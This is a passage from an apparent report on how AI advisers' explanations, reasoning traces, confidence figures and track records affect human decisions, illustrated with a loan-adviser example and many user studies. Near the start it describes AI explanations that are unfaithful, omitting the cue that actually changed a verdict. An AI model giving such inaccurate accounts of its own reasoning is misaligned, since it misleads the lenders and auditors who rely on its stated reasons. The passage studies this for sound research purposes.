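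The text may also come before the answer. Reasoning models first generate a long passage, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then generate the answer from both the question and the trace. The trace can therefore influence the answer, which a justification written afterwards cannot do. Users of commercial systems rarely see the full trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary.

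### Faithfulness and usefulness

A written explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily read that process inside the model, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes. Suppose an AI loan adviser's verdict changes from "will repay" to "will not repay" when someone adds a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the new explanation mentions only debt, it leaves out the note that changed the verdict.

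Researchers also edit the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests that cut a trace short, insert a mistake or reword it. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the missing steps probably had little effect on it. In such research, reasoning models have generally been more faithful than other language models, but not completely faithful. Faithfulness also depends on the task, so a bank can't assume a model that passed a test on exam questions will explain loan decisions faithfully.

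Even when a trace does affect the answer, readers may misunderstand how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from traces for simple maths problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed one. Eighty people then saw sentences from the traces and picked which of four earlier sentences each one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

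One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints. In the trace, "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". When that sentence was removed, the model went on to something else. "Each sprint is 60 meters" did not depend on an earlier sentence that gave the distance, since the problem also gave it and the model still had it without that sentence. Readers probably looked for the source of the fact, while the test measured what led the model to state it at that point.

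A lender deciding on one loan may need only an explanation that is easy to verify, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its advice. If the explanation gives monthly debt payments of $1,350 and a monthly income of $3,000, the lender can look up both figures, confirm that debt takes up 45% of income, and judge whether that is too much. The quality of this argument doesn't depend on whether the model used it. Faithfulness matters for questions about the model, such as whether it used the applicant's postcode or how it will treat the next applicant. A bank auditing the model for discrimination therefore needs faithful explanations.

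Users often don't make this distinction. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT, and nine of them took its responses as a more or less faithful account of how it reached its answers.

### How forceful should the wording be?

A language model can explain the same prediction in any tone, so a designer has to decide how forceful the explanation should be. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, published in May 2026, tested three levels of forcefulness with 320 participants. They used a short table of facts to predict either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, which had been told to be neutral,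 persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance:

| Measure | Expected effect of more persuasive text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lower | No significant difference among the four displays (p = 0.44) |
| Reliance on the AI | Higher | Higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but no further rise with persuasion |
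| Match between confidence and accuracy | Worse | No evidence of a difference |

The first and third hypotheses failed. The second held only in part. Explanations increased reliance, but the extremely persuasive ones increased it less than the neutral ones, possibly because their exaggerated language put people off. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading them, even though the timer started only when the full text was on the screen.

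With 80 people per display, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect of persuasion on accuracy. The participants also found out immediately when the AI had misled them, an advantage that lenders lack. Still, the results suggest that reliance depends more on whether the AI gives reasons than on how forceful those reasons are.

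Tone can nevertheless affect how critically people read. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a scene and its step-by-step reasoning in hedged, neutral or confident language. Participants' odds of reporting an error in the reasoning were about 39% lower with confident language than with neutral language. Agreement with the judgement and trust in the system hardly changed.

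### What links to evidence add

Kim and colleagues used the paragraphs they had collected from ChatGPT in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. The AI's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The first two columns below show the share of participants' answers that were correct. The other two use these shares to estimate participants' overall accuracy with an AI that is right 50% or 75% of the time.

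| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, 50% accurate AI | Overall, 75% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 63.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 65.7% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, whereas sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, adding sources to the bare answer raised sensitivity (d′) from −0.33 to 0.15 and left bias nearly unchanged. Adding an explanation instead raised d′ only to −0.17 and shifted bias further towards acceptance, from −0.61 to −0.86. Some d′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers seemed more plausible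 than its right ones.

Links help because they lead to text that the model didn't generate. If a model gets a fact wrong, its explanation may repeat the mistake, but an encyclopedia page can contradict it. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to open links, so part of this difference may reflect the kind of person who checks sources.

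Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to check the answer, and those who did spent about twice as long on the question. Explanations also made people less interested in finding out more. When the AI gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation.

Links can mislead people who don't open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but people who checked them trusted the answers less. Kim and colleagues used sources that were all real and mostly accurate, so their results show what good links can do. A bank whose system links to irrelevant documents might increase trust without improving accuracy.

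Wrong explanations sometimes contradict themselves, which can alert readers to the error. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In its wrong explanation, the AI answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent and 26.8% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have removed the harm that explanations did, but added little beyond that. They occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

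A system can also point to evidence within the case by highlighting text. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, compared highlighting with written reasoning. Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting had no notable effect. Among participating tutors, overreliance was 66% with the AI's label alone and 75% with written reasoning.

### Showing the reasoning trace

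A trace is much longer than the paragraphs in those experiments, and it may include doubts, false starts and checks that could help a reader see that an answer is unreliable. Palod and colleagues tested this with high-school graduates, who judged answers to entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Twenty-five people saw each display.

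| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided text helped people tell right answers from wrong, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Measured by d′, people told right answers from wrong about as well with the trace as with the two-sided text. The two-sided text did make people more sceptical, which is useful when accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. But each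 percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, and the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Participants were poor judges of whether the trace had helped. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found it helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Displayed "thinking" can also change how people see a system socially. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and showing supportive or expert thoughts before its replies affected how empathetic and trustworthy they found it.

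People may also use their own knowledge less when they can see an AI's reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire. They made a first decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their decision. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which had the most weight in the formula that set the right answers. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

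With the extra rating, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 points with no reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. The gains may be smaller with reasoning partly because it had already helped slightly with the first 20 candidates, leaving less room for improvement. But the higher agreement is hard to justify, because participants knew that the AI lacked the most important fact.

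The vehicle operators in the study by Mercado and colleagues also had information that the agent lacked, but that information could conflict directly with a reason on the screen. In the hiring task, the AI's reasoning about education and experience could be entirely sound and still lead to the wrong decision, because it left out personality.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040).

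Some of this gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out the steps and 75% when it didn't. In cases where the advice and explanations were equally good or bad in every group, accuracy was 94.0% with the steps and 89.6% without, and the explanations had no significant effect. The steps also had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

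Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the steps, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. The steps evidently didn't help them catch the AI's errors, although Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues suggest that they did. But the steps didn't make radiologists worse at catching errors either, whereas explanations had that effect on Khanna and colleagues' medical students. Radiologists' ability to compare each step with the scan and with years of experience may have protected them.

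### Finding the faulty step

The layout of an explanation can help people find its errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to check solutions to school maths problems. With ordinary step-by-step text, participants detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. With an interactive version that highlighted key numbers and showed one step at a time, they detected 80.6% in about 60 seconds. With an interactive graph of the steps, they detected 85.6% in 57.9 seconds. The solutions came from a pool with nine flawed solutions for every correct one, so the experiment shows more about finding errors than about recognizing sound reasoning.

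More structure in an explanation doesn't always help people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) inserted errors into some of GPT-5's solutions and showed 50 people each problem in six layouts. With plain steps, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a layout that set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% and wrongly reported errors in 19.2%, although slightly more people preferred this layout. These percentages come from few judgements; the false-alarm rates, for example, match 2 and 5 mistakes in 26. Participants could also have found an error by comparing one layout with another.

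The best layout for an AI's reasons may depend on the problem. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 204 people in which showing the reasons as a graph helped people trust the right answers on verbal problems but made them worse at this on visual ones. For both types of problem, people preferred the format that helped them less.

Omissions are hard to find in any layout because there is no wrong statement to notice. Park and colleagues introduced three kinds of error into the moral reasoning they showed participants. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. Since they also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. The researchers also examined unaltered reasoning from six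 AI models and found that omissions were the most common error.

### When prose helps

Written explanations suit school maths problems because anyone who knows arithmetic can follow each step, compare the numbers with the problem, and find any wrong line. Kim and colleagues' participants could check a factual claim only if they had sources. The people hiring candidates could follow the reasoning and knew what it lacked, but no sentence in it was visibly wrong.

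A loan explanation can be wrong in several ways. If it says that debt payments of $1,350 take up 45% of a $4,000 income, the lender can see that something is wrong, because $1,350 is 34% of $4,000. If it leaves out the applicant's second job, the conclusion may be wrong even if every sentence is true. A designer can make false figures easier to catch by linking each one to its source document, and omissions easier to catch by listing the inputs the adviser didn't use. But neither would help much with the claim that eight years in the same trade don't make up for two missed payments. No document in the file can settle that, so the lender would have to know how often the adviser has been right about similar applicants.

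## Showing how confident the system is

An AI system that advises lenders can estimate how likely its recommendation is to be right. A lender who sees "69% confident" learns how much doubt remains, even if they can't check the system's reasons. This helps only if the figure is roughly accurate, which depends partly on how the system produces it.

### Where the figure comes from

Many models calculate a probability for every possible answer and recommend the most likely one, as the three-input loan model did when it predicted "will not repay" with 69% confidence. Similarly, a neural network that sorts scans into ten diagnoses ends by turning ten scores into ten probabilities that add up to 100%.

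Agreement among several answers can also serve as a measure of confidence. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a slightly different sample of past cases, and its confidence is roughly the share of trees that favour the answer. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a developer can ask it ten times and count how many answers match. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups.

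Language models also assign a probability to each word they might write next. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For short trivia answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

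The easiest method is to ask the language model how confident it is, and it might answer "80%" or "I am not sure". The model generates this answer in the same way as any other text. Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found such answers less accurate than the model's internal probabilities, which chatbots don't usually show users.

All of these methods can miss errors in the data, because every tree in a forest works from the same file.

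### Calibration and its limits

Suppose an adviser marks 200 answers as 80% confident and 100 answers as 60% confident. Of the first 200, 130 are right (65%), and of the other 100, 60 are right (60%). The adviser is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the larger group and correct about its reliability on the smaller one. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives:

average calibration error = (200 ÷ 300) × 15 + (100 ÷ 300) × 0 = 10 percentage points

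Researchers call this the expected calibration error. With real data, they usually sort the answers into confidence bands, such as 60–80% and 80–100%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each band. The result doesn't show whether the stated confidence is too high or too low. The error would also be 10 points if the adviser had been right on 95% of the answers it marked as 80%, but users would then be too sceptical instead of too trusting.

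A developer can often correct poor calibration without retraining the model. In this example, displaying 65% wherever the system calculates 80% would reduce the calibration error to zero. But the lender would gain little, because answers marked 65% and 60% are almost equally reliable. A display of 63% for all 300 answers would also be almost perfectly calibrated, since 190 of them are right, but it wouldn't help the lender decide which ones to doubt.

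A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The adviser in the example scores 0.52. The correction doesn't affect this score, because changing the labels doesn't change which answers rank higher.

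*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of language model and task. In the paper's illustration of imperfect separation between right and wrong answers, a model with well-calibrated confidence is wrong on 25% of its answers. Cutting this to 5% by withholding the doubtful ones would mean withholding more than half of the model's correct answers.

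### When the figure can change a decision

A calibrated confidence figure may not improve anyone's decisions, even if it separates good advice from bad. Suppose half of an AI's recommendations are 90% reliable, the other half are 60% reliable, and the display shows which are which. A person who is right 55% of the time should follow all of the advice with or without the display, because even the weaker half is more reliable than their own judgement.

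A person who is right 75% of the time should follow the 90% recommendations and decide alone on the rest. They will then be right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5% of cases, compared with 75% if they always followed the AI or always ignored it. The same calculation for other people gives:

| Person's accuracy alone | Best possible without the figure | Best possible with the figure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
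| 55% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 65% | 75% | 77.5% | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| 85% | 85% | 87.5% | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Showing the system's confidence helps only people whose accuracy is between 60% and 90%, and it helps most when the person and the system are equally accurate.

This calculation assumes that there are two options, that both kinds of error are equally bad, that the person is equally accurate on every case, and that they have no other way to judge the advice. The assumption of equal accuracy is the most doubtful, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If the person is right on 85% of the cases where the AI is confident but only 65% of the others, their average is still 75%, but the best accuracy they can reach using the confidence figure falls from 82.5% to 77.5%. If they are right on only 60% of the cases where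 the AI is less confident, the gain disappears.

Relaxing the same assumption can also make the figure useful to a weaker decision-maker. Someone who is familiar with a fifth of the cases, gets 75% of those right and guesses on the rest is 55% accurate overall. If they know which cases are familiar, they can use the figure on those and follow the AI on the rest, which gives 76.5% accuracy instead of 75%.

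Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out the general case, in which the AI's confidence can take any value. The person should follow the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is at least as high as their own. If h is the person's accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy, and d is the standardized difference between the AI's confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, the best achievable accuracy is:

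accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2

Logit means log-odds, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. The person decides alone on a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong answers.

The formula implies that a less accurate AI can sometimes be the better adviser. A person who is right 75% of the time can reach a combined accuracy of 83.4% with an AI that has 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80, but only 80.7% with an AI that has 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.60. Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation. Participants did better when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

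### The pilots and the icing aid

The best-known success for confidence displays comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its confidence in each case. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

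The aid's confidence was unusually informative. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials and only 25% of low-confidence ones. Some pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy on the whole, although it meant rejecting some correct advice.

If there were only two options and the two levels of confidence were equally common, someone who always followed the icing aid would be right 57% of the time. Someone who followed its high-confidence advice and did the opposite of its low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time, without knowing anything about icing. If advice is instead 90% reliable in easy cases and 60% reliable in difficult ones, a person has to be right in more than 60% of the difficult cases to do better than always following it.

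Unlike the icing aid, a loan adviser that chooses between "will repay" and "will not repay" should never have confidence below 50% in its prediction. If one prediction is only 25% likely to be right, the adviser should make the other with 75% confidence. The pilots' results are therefore weak evidence that a lender would benefit from a confidence figure. Tatasciore and colleagues used confidence levels that corresponded to 90% and 60%, and they suggest this difference from the icing aid as one reason their display brought no overall benefit.

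### When confidence and correctness diverge

People follow confidence labels even when the labels barely indicate whether the advice is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each recommendation came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. In eight puzzles, right answers had high confidence and wrong ones had low confidence. In seven it was the reverse, and in the other five the confidence was medium.

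The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched how accurate the advice was, and by 2 points when it didn't. Participants tended to accept wrong answers labeled high confidence and to reject right ones labeled low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues describe the two groups of puzzles as calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of many answers together. When a perfectly calibrated AI is 80% confident, it is still wrong a fifth of the time, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. The 18-point gap shows how strongly the labels influenced people, but not how much a bank would gain by improving a real system's calibration.

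With practice, people can learn to correct for some kinds of miscalibration. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials each in which they had to judge, from the AI's confidence alone, whether its answer was right. They found out after each trial. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its confidence differed:

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
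|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to use a confidence figure that was consistently too high or too low about as well as the standard one. The reversed figure was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it still judged at most 12 of the last 20 trials correctly.

The conditions for learning were favourable. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the trials correctly from the confidence figure, which implies an AUC above 0.99, far better than the 0.79 for semantic entropy. Participants also received immediate feedback, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid. A bank therefore shouldn't expect its staff to work out for themselves that advice given with 80% confidence is right only 65% of the time.

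### Percentages, categories and phrases

A percentage is the only common format that lets the lender calculate whether a loan can be expected to make money. The lender in these examples needs at least an 80% chance of repayment to break even. If the screen shows "will repay, high confidence" for every prediction above 75%, some loans with that label will lose money on average, while others will make money.

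Categories are easier to take in at a glance, but people may not agree on what they mean. Fregosi and colleagues note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. Designers can reduce this problem by defining the categories, as Tatasciore and colleagues did when they told participants that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. But more precise formats don't guarantee better decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Neither a percentage nor a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 improved their use of an automated aid.

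Phrases such as "probably" and "I'm fairly sure" suit language models because users already read their answers as prose. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding that words often seem more natural than numbers, which are usually more precise and less ambiguous.

The probability people attach to a phrase like "likely" varies systematically with the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. When event frequency was held constant, they took it to mean a higher probability if the consequences were severe. "Likely to default" might therefore suggest a greater risk on a large mortgage than on a small loan, even if the model's estimate is the same for both.

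Language models' interpretation of such phrases also depends on what they already treat as true about the statement, and this bias is much larger than in people, according to research cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). A system that passes a phrase from one language model to another could therefore distort the original probability before the user sees it. Showing the number beside the phrase would avoid this.

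### What the model knows and what users think it knows

Users of language models often have to infer confidence from the way an answer is written. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information this loses. Their participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's own probabilities. The table shows the AUC for those probabilities and for the participants' estimates:

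| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations conveyed little of this information, and participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

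In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Participants gave higher estimates when the phrase expressed more confidence. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge may therefore have less effect when a long explanation follows it.

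The phrases in these experiments did not depend on the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of phrases that did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" paired with a low probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the ordinary explanations.

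However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The threshold argument predicts this for people who know less than their adviser, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better answer. It could still help a person who can look up the answer, ask a colleague or postpone the decision, but the experiment offered none of these choices.

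### Highlighting uncertain words

A single confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. Some designers therefore highlight the words to which the model assigned a low probability. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025) with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. They coloured words red if the model gave them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%.

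Another group saw advice that ended with a standard reminder to verify the information. A further group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out the answer. A control group saw ordinary advice.

Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. The table covers the logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's:

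| Advice | Switched to right advice | Did not switch to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

Highlighting made participants significantly better at resisting wrong advice, but they also seemed less willing to accept right advice (p = 0.1). In signal detection terms, highlighting mostly changed their bias (c), from −0.28 to +0.13, and increased their sensitivity only slightly. On the bean task, it made them less likely to adopt the AI's estimate in full when that estimate was better than their own.

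Highlighting had other drawbacks. Participants who saw highlighted advice spent longer on it and rated it less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one.

One likely reason for the poor results is that a word's probability depends on how many alternatives would fit, as well as on the model's knowledge. If "big" and "large" would both fit a sentence, each may have a low probability even though neither is wrong. A false number may have a high probability, and so no highlighting, because it follows almost inevitably from an error two sentences earlier. Bo and colleagues didn't tell participants how they had chosen the words to highlight, so participants couldn't allow for this.

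The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of appropriate reliance to overreliance (p = 0.04), even though it was the same for every answer and so didn't show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to check the reasoning. But it didn't significantly improve the ratio on the bean task, and with 12 tests of this ratio in the study, one result at that level could easily arise by chance. Users might also learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

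### Sets of possible answers

An adviser can also express doubt by recommending several answers. Conformal prediction is a method of choosing how many to show. For example, a hospital might have 999 past scans with confirmed diagnoses and want the displayed diagnoses to include the right one at least 95% of the time. A program looks up the probability that the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis for each past scan. If that probability was at least 8% for 950 of the scans, the program displays every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8% for a new scan. It might display one diagnosis for a clear scan and four for an ambiguous one.

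The 95% is an average over all scans, so it doesn't apply to each set separately, and it holds only if new scans resemble the old ones. The method is also less useful when there are only two possible answers. An AI loan adviser, for example, would show either one prediction or both, and if it showed both, the lender would learn only that the prediction is uncertain.

Trials of conformal sets with people have been fairly encouraging. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. Varying the size of the set with the model's uncertainty therefore seems to help. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested 600 people and found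 that conformal sets were no better than simpler displays of the model's top answers for easy images, but were better for images unlike those in the model's training data.

A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is most likely. A doctor who sees three diagnoses may assume that they are equally likely when their probabilities are 80%, 10% and 9%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that decision theory gives a single best way to use calibrated probabilities, but not prediction sets. Sets can also contain poor candidates. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for cell images with labels from several experts, and found that the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

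The benefits may also be uneven. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports randomized trials in which the sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Adjusting the method so that the sets contained the right answer equally often for every group made the inequality worse, possibly because the program must then show longer sets for groups it predicts less accurately, and a longer set rules out fewer answers.

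Some systems don't let the person choose anything outside the set. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires, and an AI limited the actions they could take. They scored about 30% higher than people who played alone and over 2% higher than the AI. This is a small synergy, and the players achieved it without having to judge when to trust the AI. However, nobody can correct the system when the best action is missing from the set.

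### Borrowed confidence

The threshold rule compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's own, so it fails if seeing the AI's confidence distorts how people judge their own chance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested this by having 270 people predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and stated their confidence in each. The AI was 80% accurate, and its average confidence was also 80%. Participants were 64% accurate on their own.

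While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. Part of this shift remained after they stopped working with the AI. The shift was smaller among participants who learned after each prediction whether it was right.

Their accuracy didn't change, so the shift was harmful for most people. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, and moving closer to its confidence level made their overconfidence worse. In the first stage, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was no longer detectable in the later stages.

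A person who is right 64% of the time should follow advice that is 70% reliable. But if their self-confidence rises to 75%, they will keep their own answer. The results fit this pattern when the AI served as an adviser: participants with worse-calibrated confidence rejected more correct advice and made less accurate final decisions, although these correlations were modest.

The experiment had no group that worked with the AI without seeing its confidence, and the AI's average confidence was the same for everyone, so practice or the AI's predictions may have caused some of the shift. Li and colleagues note that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general boost in confidence wouldn't explain. But unusually high ratings tend to fall on a second measurement. A stronger test would show one group an AI with 60% average confidence and another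 an AI with 90%.

Asking people to answer first may not prevent the AI's confidence from influencing their own. Participants in this study always stated their prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so the influence must have carried over from earlier cases. A lender who has seen "90% confident" all morning may be more certain about the next applicant even before seeing the AI's advice.

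## Showing how reliable the system has been

A confidence figure comes from the model's own calculations, so it can be wrong whenever they are. A bank can compile a track record from past outcomes without looking inside the model. It can give lenders an overall figure, a figure for similar cases, and a description of the adviser's known strengths and weaknesses, such as "often wrong about self-employed applicants with no tax return".

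### One figure for every applicant

The loan adviser in the earlier example was right on 78% of 1,000 past loans and on 62% of those to self-employed applicants. If 200 of the 1,000 borrowers were self-employed, it was right on 124 of their loans and on 656 of the other 800, or 82%. A lender who knows only the overall figure can decide whether to follow the adviser in general. For example, a lender who is right 70% of the time alone should always follow it and will then be right 78% of the time. But the figure is the same for every applicant, so the lender can't use it to tell which recommendations to doubt.

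With the two separate figures, the same lender should follow the adviser on the 800 applicants and decide alone on the other 200. If the lender is 70% accurate on both groups, that gives 656 + 140 = 796 right decisions, or 79.6%. The gain is small because the adviser is weak on only a fifth of applicants and the lender is only 8 points better on those. As with a confidence figure, a lender who is less accurate than the adviser even where the adviser is weak gains nothing.

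An overall accuracy figure also depends on the mix of cases it was measured on. At a branch where 60% of applicants are self-employed, the same adviser would be right only 70% of the time.

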